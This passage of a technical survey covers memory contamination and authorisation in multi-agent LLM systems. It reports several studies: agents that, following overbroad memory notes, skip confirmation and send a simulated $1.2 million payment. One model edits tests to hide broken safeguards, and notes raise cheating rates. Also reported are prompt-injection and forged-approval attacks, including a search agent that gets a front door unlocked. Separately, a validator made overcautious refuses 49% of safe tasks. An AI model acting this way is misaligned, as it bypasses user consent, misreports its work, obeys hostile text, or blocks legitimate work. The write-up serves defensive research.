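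The experiments used 34 such conventions in two systems. EHRAgent writes code to query hospital databases and saves each question with the code that answered it. It worked on two collections of patient records, MIMIC-III and eICU. MURMUR simulates a Slack workspace in which an agent sees everyone's earlier conversations with it. The later tasks were all tasks the agent solved without the convention. With the convention in the shared state, it failed in 60% of runs on MIMIC-III, 71% on eICU and 57% in Slack. In one Slack case, a user had agreed that #general was only for official announcements. Another user then asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was #general, and the agent posted it in #random.

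These rates don't measure how often contamination would happen in ordinary use. EHRAgent's memory held only five entries and the agent retrieved four of them for each question, so it was almost certain to see the convention. A real memory might hold thousands of entries, but search software favours those that resemble the question, and a convention is most likely to mislead when the new question is similar to the one it came from.

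### Cleaning entries before storage

Yang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each exchange before the agent stored it. The model kept the basic request and the facts, and removed the user's own definitions, formats and methods. If it could not separate them safely, the agent stored nothing. The table shows the percentage of contaminated runs before and after this change:

| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
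|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59 → 28 | 89 → 63 | 83 → 0 |
| Transformation | 69 → 47 | 67 → 7 | 20 → 7 |
| Procedural | 44 → 41 | 64 → 50 | 67 → 7 |
| All | 60 → 41 | 71 → 33 | 57 → 6 |

Cleaning worked well in Slack because the conventions existed only in the message text. In EHRAgent they were also in the stored code, which cleaning left largely unchanged. One user asked for only the size of the change in a patient's respiration, and the agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. Cleaning removed that instruction from the question but kept the code. When a later user asked for the ordinary change, from the first reading to the last, the agent reused the code and answered 26 instead of −1. The code may have been wrong even for the first user, since the highest and lowest readings need not be the first and last.

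A rounding rule may sit in a single function call, which a program could find and delete, but a counting method can shape the whole query, so there may be no single line to remove. This fits the small improvement in procedural contamination on the hospital data. Transformation contamination may differ so much between the two hospital collections because MIMIC-III's more complicated structure makes the agent copy stored code more often. The figure for each type is based on only three to seven conventions, so small differences in the table mean little.

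Yang and colleagues suggest having the agent write new code from the cleaned question, which would give up some of the time saved by reusing code. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with summaries of hostile conversations, which could pass a toxicity filter and still make later agents more hostile. Cleaning the conversation before summarising it greatly reduced this effect, whereas cleaning the finished summary could leave it intact. In both systems, cleaning works best before the agent turns the original text into code or a summary.

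Users may not notice the contamination that remains. On eICU without cleaning, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers. On MIMIC-III, 41% of the failures produced no answer, which users can at least notice.

### Do newer models keep the limits?

Yang and colleagues ran their agents on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models: Qwen 3.6, DeepSeek v4-flash, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one setup, agents shared both working methods and users' preferences. Each preference from another user was labeled with its source, and agents were instructed not to follow it. An audit of failed tasks still found agents applying other users' preferences.

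Hu and colleagues recommend that agents share only methods. For example, an agent might follow a shared instruction to check the user's naming convention before writing code, then look up the convention in that user's own memory. On a test of coding for particular users, all four models scored 1.3 to 7.6 points higher out of 100 this way than when they also saw other users' preferences. Misuse of those preferences may not explain the whole gap, because they also took up three of the ten places in each search result.

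Sharing methods helped most when an agent lacked experience. On web tasks, it raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points over private memory when the user's agent had never worked on the same website. When nearly every user's agent already had that experience, Qwen gained nothing from sharing.

Notes can also lose their limits within one user's memory. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents wrote notes about this instruction, and the researchers gave the notes to new sessions with high-stakes tasks. In one example, an agent sent a simulated payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check in under 1% of runs without the notes and in 35% to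 81% of runs with them, depending on the model and tasks.

To find out where the limit disappears, let H be the original conversation and m the memory of it, and let sc(·) be the set of situations that each one covers. The agent has written too broad a note if

sc(m) ⊄ sc(H).

A judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instructions they were based on. An agent can also misread a memory that states its limits correctly. A raw transcript has the same scope as the conversation, so any misuse must come from how the agent reads it. Transcripts of the same chores led the two models to skip checks in 10% to 60% of runs. Better notes would therefore help but not be enough.

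In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions updating outdated software tests for code that was correct. They then faced 50 cases where the test was right and the code had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. In 82% of runs with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. The rate was 1% with transcripts of the same sessions and 3% with no memory. Updating the test was right only when the code was correct, and a note such as "when a test disagrees, update the test" leaves out that condition.

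More capable models do not reliably avoid the problem. On a benchmark where agents can pass only by cheating, the notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while the stronger Fable 5's rate went from 18% to 19%. Liang and colleagues studied later sessions with the same user, so they did not measure spread between users. If a team pooled such notes, every agent would get the same overbroad rule.

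### When a lost limit becomes a lost permission

User C received a wrong answer from data that C was allowed to query, and no secret reached anyone, so an access check would have found nothing to block. Testing an answer's accuracy would not reveal unauthorised access, because the answer can still be correct. The two failures need different defences, although both can begin when software drops the conditions attached to an entry.

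The payment run is a third kind of unauthorised action, because the note lost a limit on the user's consent. The user had agreed to let the agent delete one file without confirmation. Once the note read "do not ask for confirmation", that consent appeared to cover payments as well. The agent's technical permissions had not changed, but its duty to ask had been the only remaining barrier to making the payments.

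An entry can also gain authority by losing its source. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, for example that the user lives in Seattle, but in one the user makes the claim and in the other it comes only from a source without the user's authority, such as a third party's report. If the memory entry from each conversation reads "The user lives in Seattle", an agent may later change the user's profile because of a third party's claim, without the user's authority, even if the claim is true.

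Zhan and colleagues tested seven ways of writing memories, each with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims gained authority that their source did not have. The remaining combination stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, 18% of these claims gained authority, and many of the others never entered memory. When agents received a claim without its source, they took the unauthorised action in 50% of cases. In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, the rate was 16.9%. It fell to zero when the software stored a label for each claim's authority, and agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

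### A fact without an owner

A missing owner can remove the access rule itself. Deng (2026), in *Entity-Collision*, a paper about searching agents' memories, describes such a bug in an appendix. Deng had built Engram, an open-source memory system in which every entry has a field for its owner. The bug worked as follows:

1. Alice's agent saves the note "I am meeting Mallory at 3pm at the Whitebridge", with Alice as the owner.
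2. A background program asks a language model to extract facts from recent notes. The model returns "Alice meets Mallory at the Whitebridge".
3. The program saves this as a new entry. Its record of the extraction names no agent, so the owner field stays empty.
4. Bob searches for "Mallory" and receives the fact.

Engram's rule for an agent with access only to its own memories was, in effect,

may read(agent, entry) if owner(entry) = agent or owner(entry) is empty.

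The second condition existed because Engram also stores general patterns that belong to no one and are meant for everybody. But an empty field could also mean that nobody had filled it in, and the rule treated both cases the same way. As a result, the content of Alice's note became public even though the original stayed private, and Bob could find that content with an ordinary search.

The fix was one line, "fact_memory.agent_id = memory.agent_id", which gives each fact the owner of the note it came from. Four tests now check that facts from Alice's notes belong to Alice, facts from Bob's notes belong to Bob, facts from system notes remain open to all, and a batch with notes from both users keeps each user's facts separate. Deng found the bug before any outside user was exposed to it.

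Deng concludes that any step that creates an entry without naming an agent will give it system-wide scope by default. The mistake would be easier to notice if an empty field meant that nobody could read the entry. Alice would then have lost access to her own fact and might have reported the problem. Under this default, entries meant for everybody would need an explicit mark.

Two other Engram programs compared entries without taking their owners into account. One discarded a new note if it closely resembled an existing one, even if the existing note belonged to someone else. If Bob saved a note similar to Alice's private one, Engram dropped his, and his later searches found nothing because he could not read hers. He could then infer that someone else had a similar note. The other program hid the less important of two near-duplicates, so one user's note could hide another's. Deng changed both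 programs to take ownership into account.

### A check that covered only the company

An entry with the right labels can still leak if the software ignores those labels when an agent reads the entry. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports such a fault in MemClaw, a memory service in commercial use. MemClaw's customers, called tenants, divide their agents into groups called fleets. Each agent has a trust level, and only agents at level 2 or above may read rows from other fleets.

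An agent could fetch a row directly by its identifier. MemClaw had already established which agent was asking, but the code that handled the request checked only

tenant(row) = tenant(agent).

For a row meant for one fleet, it should also have required

fleet(row) = fleet(agent) or trust(agent) ≥ 2.

The researchers tested this on May 30, 2026 with one read of each type, and MemClaw returned the row every time. They reported the fault, and the company repaired it the next day. They then ran a larger test:

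| Read | Should it succeed? | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 agent, another fleet's row | No | Succeeded | 0 of 36 succeeded |
| Level 2 agent, another fleet's row | Yes | Succeeded | 36 of 36 succeeded |
| Agent, its own fleet's row | Yes | Succeeded | 12 of 12 succeeded |

MemClaw now responds to a forbidden request as if the row did not exist, so the agent does not learn that the row is there. Before the repair, an agent needed only a row's identifier to access it, as with the memories in Amazon's AgentCore. An identifier can end up in a log or a message, so it gives much weaker protection than a capability token.

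The paper also reports that all 164 reads across fleets or agents succeeded in a larger test before the repair. Those reads used a key that authorised its holder to read everything in the company, so the figure does not measure the fault. The evidence for the fault is the single forbidden read and an inspection of the code, and nobody can repeat the read now that MemClaw has changed. The researchers were testing their own group's product, which is a reason for caution about the favourable results, but they had little incentive to invent a security fault.

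Separately, searches that the researchers limited to one fleet still returned a row outside the intended scope in 72 of 164 cases. These searches also used the company-wide key, so the errors show an unreliable filter rather than a broken permission. An agent that relies on the filter is likely to include the wrong team's information in its answer.

MemClaw could also fail to record that a fact was no longer valid. When a new fact contradicts an old one, MemClaw is supposed to mark the old one as outdated, and it did so in all 90 tests where both facts entered the store. But an earlier check rejected near-duplicates, and it can mistake a correction for a duplicate when the wording is similar, as in "the service runs in region A" and "the service runs in region B". The check rejected 206 of 400 writes, partly because the test sentences were repetitive. If it rejects a correction, every agent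 that reads the outdated fact still sees it as current.

### Leaks between colleagues

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) measures how often shared agents leak information between the colleagues who use them. Its benchmark has 265 invented workplace scenarios, such as assigning work or planning a patient's discharge from hospital. Nobody attacks the system, and agents can complete every task without revealing anything improper.

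Each piece of information has one label that records whether the task requires it and another that lists which people may see it. An agent scheduling a meeting, for example, may need to know that a colleague is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the colleague has a medical appointment. Having two labels makes it possible to tell improper use in a task from exposure to the wrong person.

The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in three arrangements. All the agents had strong instructions to protect privacy, and none had long-term memory. The table gives the range across the models:

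| Arrangement | Improper information shared | Information exposed to the wrong person | Runs with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 19–50% | 100% by definition | 100% |
| One agent per person, with a coordinator | 13–58% | 11–25% | 84–100% |
| One agent per person, in direct contact | 9–48% | 10–34% | 80–100% |

The last column counts a run as a failure if the agents leak a single item or miss a single fact they need, so a failure rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of the information leaked. The first two percentage columns count an item as leaked if it leaked in any of three attempts. Separate agents leaked less, partly because they exchanged less information overall, and they missed more of the facts the tasks required.

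The researchers then gave each GPT-5.6 Sol agent in direct contact a private memory and access to a common one. The agents found more of the facts they needed and sent fewer improper items in messages. But exposure to the wrong person rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions. Every agent could read everything in the common memory, so saving a colleague's appointment there exposed it to the whole team. The benchmark counts this as exposure even if nobody reads the entry, much as So and colleagues counted exposure to a password separately from its use.

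The models were good at leaving out information unrelated to the task. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a single agent, it shared only 0.2% of unrelated personal details. But it shared 36% of private details attached to a useful fact, like the reason for the colleague's absence, and 43% of items that only seemed relevant to the decision. People don't always agree on who may see an item either. Human reviewers matched the benchmark's labels in 81% of cases.

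Adding a program that checked what the single agent had gathered reduced improper sharing from 25% to about 6%. It also reduced the share of necessary facts the agent kept, from 97% to 78%.

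## Limiting what a credential can do when agents pass on work

Operators can limit what each agent may do with its credentials instead of filtering what agents tell each other. Filters tend to remove useful facts along with private ones. Limiting credentials matters most when one agent hands work to another, because the second agent acts with authority that came from someone else.

### Three sets that must agree

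Let U be the set of actions that the user behind a request may take, A the set that the agent may take, and T the set that the task requires. An action x should go ahead only if

x ∈ U ∩ A ∩ T.

The attack on ServiceNow's agents shows why T is necessary. U and A both included copying the confidential ticket. Only T would have excluded it, because the administrator had asked for work on a different ticket. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts any action outside the smallest set that a request needs as privilege escalation.

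The table applies the rule to creating and approving payments, and to agents R and S, which could together read customer records and send email:

| Action | On behalf of | In U | In A | In T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a payment for an invoice | Purchasing clerk | yes | yes | yes |
| Approve that payment | Purchasing clerk | no | yes | no |
| R reads a customer's record | Accountant | yes | yes | yes |
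| R writes a note about the delivery | Accountant | yes | yes | yes |
| S reads the note | Delivery planner | yes | yes | yes |
| S emails the courier | Delivery planner | yes | yes | yes |

The rule blocks the approval even if the clerk's agent has borrowed the approving agent's credential or asked that agent for help, as long as the request carries the clerk's identity. The rule also reduces the number of permission combinations that pooled credentials create. If an agent's task needs only 3 of its 30 pooled permissions, 3 pairs remain instead of 435.

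A false note saying that finance has checked an invoice can still lead an agent to approve the payment. If that agent works for a finance manager whose standing task is to approve checked invoices, the approval may appear to be in all three sets. To prevent this, the software has to look up the sign-off in the finance system.

The rule allows everything in the last four rows, even though the customer's hospital stay could pass from the record to the courier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes a graph of who gave authority to whom from a graph of where content came from and where it can go. The three sets describe only the first graph, which helps explain why the rule allows this.

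### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

T is the hardest set to write down, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance. A user who asks an agent to "triage these tickets" states a goal, which somebody has to translate into permitted actions. Common permission names such as "files.read" don't specify which files, for what purpose or until when. An agent investigating why sales fell in one region can't know at the start which spreadsheets will matter, so a narrow list of permitted files would stop its work, while a wide one would remove most of the protection.

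The operator could instead grant permission for each action as the agent proposes it. But if a language model decides what the task requires, planted text may cause it to permit actions outside the original task. If the user decides, frequent requests are tiring, and the user may start granting broad, lasting approvals to avoid them.

*Authorization Architectures* suggests matching the check to the risk. Low-risk reads would need only a narrow token and a log entry, and the service would check medium-risk operations automatically. The user would have to approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The sales investigation consists mostly of reads, so it would seldom need the user's approval. However, an agent that reads widely has more confidential data to leak, so it should have few ways to send anything out.

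### Narrowing a token before passing it on

Attenuation means passing on a credential with fewer rights than the giver holds. An ordinary password cannot be attenuated, because anyone with a copy can do everything it allows. The issuer could create a weaker credential for each handover, but an agent would have to request it every time.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a capability token that any holder can narrow alone. It uses a keyed hash H, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. In their example, a storage service with a secret key K creates a token from a random number n, and a holder then adds two conditions:

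s₀ = H(K, n)

s₁ = H(s₀, "chunks 100 to 500")

s₂ = H(s₁, "read only")

A coordinating agent that holds s₀ can add both conditions and give a helper n, the text of the conditions and s₂. The helper can add further conditions, but it can't remove "read only", because it would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. When the helper makes a request, the service recalculates the chain from K, compares the result with s₂, and checks that the request meets every condition.

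In another example, a forum with access to chunks 100 to 500 gives a user a token for only chunk 235. The token works from only one network address and expires a week before the forum's own. A condition can also require recent proof from another service, for example that the user still belongs to a group. Such a check would have helped with the consultant's subagent, which could still read the client's merger folder after the client withdrew access.

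Conditions work only if the service can evaluate them. A storage service can check a chunk number, but it can't easily check whether a read serves the purpose "prepare the quarterly report". Macaroons are also bearer credentials, so anyone who has a copy can use it unless a condition prevents it. If ten helpers post their narrow tokens on a shared board without such a condition, each helper can use all ten.

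*Robust Composition* describes Redell's caretaker, a way to withdraw access. The giver places a small program between the recipient and the resource, and the program forwards requests until the giver switches it off. Everyone who received access through the program then loses it at the same time, however many times agents have passed it on. Sending every request through the extra program adds a delay that macaroons avoid.

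### Recording who acts for whom

Companies that already use OAuth tokens, like those Drift held for its customers, can trade one token for another under *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. An agent sends the user's token and its own to a token server, and names the service and the rights it needs. The server can reply with a narrower token for that service.

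If the new token names only the user, the service can't tell that an agent is involved. The standard calls this impersonation. Under delegation, the token also names the agent acting for the user. If a coordinator gave the job to a delivery agent, the token can list the delivery agent as the current actor and the coordinator as an earlier one, along with any other agents back to the first request.

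This history helps investigators, but the standard forbids services from using most of it in access decisions. Services may consider the user and the current agent, but earlier agents are listed for information only. A lock service that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a request because an untrusted search agent started it, though the token server can still refuse to issue the token.

Two proposals address other gaps in the standard. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain over several exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent agents across different kinds of token.

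Chains of delegation are also hard to revoke. An exchange creates no firm link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the first may leave later ones valid. Suppose each token lasts five minutes, and in a chain of four agents, each token is exchanged for the next agent's token just before it expires. If the user cancels the first token right after its exchange, the other three agents can continue the chain for almost 15 minutes.

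If no token could outlast the one it came from, the whole chain would end after five minutes. Macaroons work this way automatically because the service checks every time limit in the token. Longer jobs would need a renewed grant, which would interrupt them but give the operator a regular chance to stop them.

### Tokens for one service or one holder

A service can also spread authority by passing on a token it receives. Suppose an agent sends its token to a calendar server, which then uses it to query a payroll service. If the payroll service accepts the token, the calendar server has gained access that nobody meant to give it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term "token passthrough" for cases where a server forwards a token without checking that it was meant for that server.

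The current rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard behind Asana's connector for AI assistants, forbid the practice. The software requesting a token must name the server where it will use it, and the server must reject tokens meant for other services. According to the protocol's *Security Considerations*, a server that calls another service uses a separate token for that call.

These rules don't cover every server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional and advises developers not to apply its rules to servers that communicate with the agent as local programs. Those servers normally take credentials from the settings of the computer they run on, where other agents may be able to read them.

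Many live servers also fall short of the rules. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote servers that use the protocol. Over 40% offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

Restricting a token to one service doesn't stop another agent from using a copy there. The issuer can prevent this by binding the token to its holder, who then has to prove possession of a private key. A copy posted on a message board is useless without that key, but agents that share a machine or a service account may share the key too. Binding also doesn't prevent confused deputies, because the rightful holder can still make a request for another agent and post the answer.

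### A search agent and a front door

Ji and colleagues tested an attack in a simulated home where agents broadcast messages to one another. The user installs a web browser app from an outside supplier, and the app includes a search agent with hidden instructions. Whenever the user searches, the agent first broadcasts "Help me unlock the front door." The smart lock agent then unlocks the door, although the search agent has no permission to use the lock.

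Their defence, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, which means that fixed rules apply to all agents and no agent can change them. SEAgent labels each agent, tool and database, and records the path that information takes during a request. One rule blocks any tool above low sensitivity if the path to it includes an unverified agent. Here the path was

search agent → smart lock agent → unlock door,

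so SEAgent blocked the last step. A check of only the smart lock agent's own permissions would have allowed it.

The door attack was a single case study, but SEAgent also stopped every attack in two larger sets of prompt injection tests. In one of them, AgentDojo, 39% of attacks succeeded without a defence. The researchers designed the rules for these types of attack and checked the labels themselves, so an operator with less suitable rules or labels may get worse results.

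SEAgent also assumes that agents exceed their task only when an adversary prompts them, but OpenAI's agents did so in July without an adversary prompting them. A search agent from a verified source might decide that opening the door would help with its task. Its trusted label would let the request through, unless the agent had already read text from an unverified source.

False alarms were rare when one agent worked alone. SEAgent wrongly blocked two of 214 ordinary tasks in a version of the API-Bank benchmark. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues note that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these errors, but anyone can edit it, so this would also admit planted text. They did not apply the rules in their tests with teams of agents, so the false alarm rate there is unknown.

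Some rules can prompt the user for a decision instead of blocking an action. The user may refuse, allow the action once or always allow that pattern. The last choice creates a permanent exception that overrides other rules. A user who chose it so that the search agent could let in a courier would also permit every later request along the same path.

Another SEAgent rule blocks an email if the path to it includes a read of sensitive personal data. This could stop R and S if both acted during one request. But if R leaves a note one day and S reads it the next, SEAgent will have cleared its record of the path by then, and would miss the connection unless the notes carried a suitable label.

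### A forged approval in shared memory

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such limits still work when an agent in the middle of a team fails. In the paper's LangGraph system, a Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor, and all four share one store. Only the Executor can change the database, which holds details of 1,000 emails.

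Of the 60 tasks, 36 were safe and 24 unsafe. Before acting on a task, the Executor could require a signed, single-use token for that task. It could also require a separate program to confirm that a written policy allowed the action.

For the attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. Without the checks, the Executor carried out every unsafe task. With both checks, it carried out none in three repetitions, although the Validator still approved them all. Because a fixed routine forged the approvals, the result doesn't show how often a language model would accept a false memory.

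The researchers then tested each check separately against an attacker who also had the key for signing tokens:

| Checks by the Executor | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

A signature shows that an approval came from someone with the key, but not that the action is permitted. Keys can also leak, as Artifactory's signing key did in July. Signed tokens should still help against attackers who don't have the key, but the experiment didn't measure that benefit separately.

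The first policy copied the safe and unsafe labels that the researchers used to score the tasks, so its perfect result shows only that the program enforced it. A second policy, which listed permitted actions and resources without using those labels, also stopped every unsafe task. This is better evidence, although the same group wrote both policies. The second policy checks only the type of action and the resources involved, so it could still let the Executor change the wrong record within a permitted group.

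In another attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval. No unsafe task went ahead, even without the checks, but the forgery made the Validator overly cautious, and it refused 49% of the safe tasks. Limits on the Executor can't correct such refusals. Adding an agent that removed false approval claims before the Validator read them cut the refusals to 7%.

### What existing systems provide

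Dantuluri and Sundi checked LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the Model Context Protocol's rules against eight requirements, including narrower rights at each handover and access decisions made outside the model. The three frameworks met none of the requirements by default. The protocol met some but doesn't narrow rights at each handover. Cai and colleagues found a similar gap in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, whose standard installation didn't limit subagents to the resources for their role.

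Dantuluri and Sundi also judged nine standards and found that none met all the requirements. The table gives their assessment of four. DPoP is a standard for binding a token to its holder's key:

| Standard | Records the chain | Narrows rights | Binds the token to its holder | Short lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
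| DPoP | No | No | Yes | No |
| Model Context Protocol | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

They then built a broker, a program between agents and tools, that combines all four properties. At each handover it issues a short-lived token with narrower rights, bound to the receiving agent, and it checks every tool call. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in one test, and each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second. But a stolen token worked when the researchers let an attacker present another agent's identity.

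To measure how far damage could spread, the researchers simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker took control of a subagent. The subagent could take all 8,100 possible actions with a shared credential, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker. This difference follows largely from the design, because the simulated tasks needed very few actions. The tests used no live model, so they don't show whether agents could finish realistic work under such tight limits. Both researchers work for VotalAI, a company that sells similar protection.

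An agent can also misuse a valid, narrow token. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this against CaMeL, a system that plans an agent's tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the identification number in a recent message. An attacker had added a different number to the message, and the agent made the planned calls but gave the attacker access. A token that allowed only one grant of access would have permitted the same mistake. A token could also limit agent S to one email to one courier within five minutes, and that email could still mention the hospital.

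## Separating stores and tracking where data came from

To keep the hospital stay out of the courier's email, an operator has to control where data goes as well as what each credential permits. The strictest way is to give agents R and S no shared store. An operator can also let them share a store that checks who owns each entry, or let data move between them with a label that limits where it can go.

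### A store for each user

An agent can't retrieve another user's notes from a store that doesn't contain them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes MemLeak, an experiment by Mudgal and colleagues with simulated users. Searches of a pooled memory returned other users' entries, which led to disclosures. Three changes each blocked this path: splitting the store by user, restricting the search to entries with the right owner, and checking the owner of every entry returned.

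The filter and the check protect users only if they run on every path from the store to an agent. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) cites a report that the memory system AgentMemory had left the agent filter out of a shared search function. Checking after the search can also leave an agent with too few results. If a search returns the five closest entries and four belong to other users, the agent receives only one, even if its own user has other useful entries further down the list. The tianpan.co blog post *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) rejects filtering after retrieval and recommends that the database enforce the separation. Mudgal and colleagues' result suggests that a late check can work, but developers are less likely to leave out a rule that the database enforces.

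A split store still needs a reliable way to tell users apart. OSV's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw in the chat memory of Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications. Spring AI supplied a default conversation identifier. If developers didn't override it, conversations with that identifier were in effect in one store, which could expose one user's data to another.

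*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that separation must also apply when a system merges, publishes, deletes or audits memories. Engram, the memory system that turned Alice's private note into a public fact, failed at one of these later steps.

Splitting an agent's notes by user barely lowers its performance when users don't need one another's notes. In the online shop that So and colleagues tested, the agent's task score was 97 with notes split by customer, 99 with pooled notes and 98 with no memory.

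An operator can also divide one user's memory by subject, so that health notes are less likely to turn up in a work email. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested this with seven models. Fixed subject areas reduced leakage between subjects in six of them, and areas that adapted to the content reduced it in all seven.

### One store with an enforced rule

Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, put the check in a central program, the kernel, which handles every read. One agent records a user's lasting preferences, another records the current task, and a third answers questions. Agent a may read entry m if

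owner(m) = a or policy(m) = shared.

The kernel treats a missing or malformed policy as private, the safer default that Engram lacked.

In 450 trials with every entry private, no agent received another agent's memories. In another 450, the first two agents shared their entries, while conversation records stayed private by default. The kernel retrieved 1,798 entries in those trials, none of them conversation records. This is good evidence that the rule works in ordinary use, but Lum and Zhang did not attack it or test mixed sharing settings.

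The rule also doesn't establish which user a request concerns. If a request lacks a user identifier, the kernel tries the most recently registered session, then a list of known users. If it guessed wrong, it would apply the rule to another person's memories. Lum and Zhang acknowledge that an agent might deliberately cause this by registering a session first.

A judge model rated how well the answers used the user's profile, on a scale from 1 to 5:

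| Model | Private memories | Shared through the kernel | Whole profile and task in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 4.69 | 4.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.07 | 3.87 | 4.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.24 | 3.63 | 3.71 |

The gain from sharing is large partly because the answering agent had nothing to work with otherwise. The private version also lacked the kernel's other features, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. Putting everything in the prompt worked about as well but was slower. With GPT-4o, it took 19.2 seconds per answer, compared with 7.5 seconds through the kernel.

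Lum and Zhang's rule controls only reading, so a faulty agent could still fill the shared memory with false preferences. *AIM* (2026), which also uses one store for all users, lets only an entry's creator change or delete it, even when the entry is public. This would prevent the overwriting that CrewAI's shared memory allows, but it wouldn't stop an agent from adding false entries. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) divides memory more finely, into entries for everyone, for one user, for one agent, or for one user with one agent. Protected personal details can be kept only in entries for their owner or for their owner with one agent.

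These rules determine who may read an entry, but they don't track where its contents go afterwards. R may read the customer's record and S may read R's note, so an ownership check would approve both reads but wouldn't check the email.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information flow control attaches a label to data and carries it along whenever an agent uses the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind called FIDES. In one version, the label L(x) is the set of people who may read item x. The method has four steps:

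1. Software gives each item a label when it enters the system.
2. An agent that has read items x₁ to xₙ takes the strictest combination of their labels, L(x₁) ∩ … ∩ L(xₙ). Only people allowed to read every item remain in the set.
3. Anything the agent writes inherits this label.
4. Before the agent sends data, ordinary code checks that every recipient is in the set, and refuses the action if one is not.

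Suppose the accountant and the delivery planner may read customer records, and the courier may see only the delivery schedule:

| Item | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Customer's record | Accountant, planner |
| Delivery schedule | Accountant, planner, courier |
| R's note, written after reading both | Accountant, planner |
| S's draft email, written after reading the note and the schedule | Accountant, planner |

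The courier isn't in the last set, so the software blocks the email without needing to recognise that "hospital" is sensitive. The label stays with the note, so the check works even if S reads the note days later, when SEAgent would have cleared its record of the path.

The labels have to follow messages between agents, because checking only the final answer misses leaks along the way. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found leakage between agents in an average of 68.8% of cases across five models, compared with 27.2% in final outputs. Privacy instructions are a weak substitute for labels. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting summaries despite explicit instructions to protect privacy.

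FIDES also labels data by whether it comes from a trusted source. One untrusted input makes the agent's whole context untrusted, and FIDES then blocks consequential actions. If a stranger's email tells the agent to forward the user's messages, the agent may try to do so, but FIDES stops it from sending email to an outside address.

### Using data without reading it

The same check would block a harmless email that asks the courier to wait. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding data from the agent's model. When a tool returns a restricted item, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool while its own context keeps a less restrictive label.

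This is enough for tasks that need the same actions whatever the data contains. If T(d) is the set of action sequences that solve a task with data d, Costa and colleagues call the task data independent when

⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅,

taken over all the data the agent might encounter. Sending a named report to a manager is such a task. Completing whatever is due today in a to-do app is not, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do. S's work also depends on the data, since it has to learn which deliveries must wait.

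For these tasks, FIDES can give the variable to a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. S could ask whether the delivery must wait, with "yes" and "no" as the only allowed answers. The operator could then let S use that answer in an email. An answer with k possible values reveals at most log₂ k bits, so this one reveals at most one bit. The operator must also limit the number of questions, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities.

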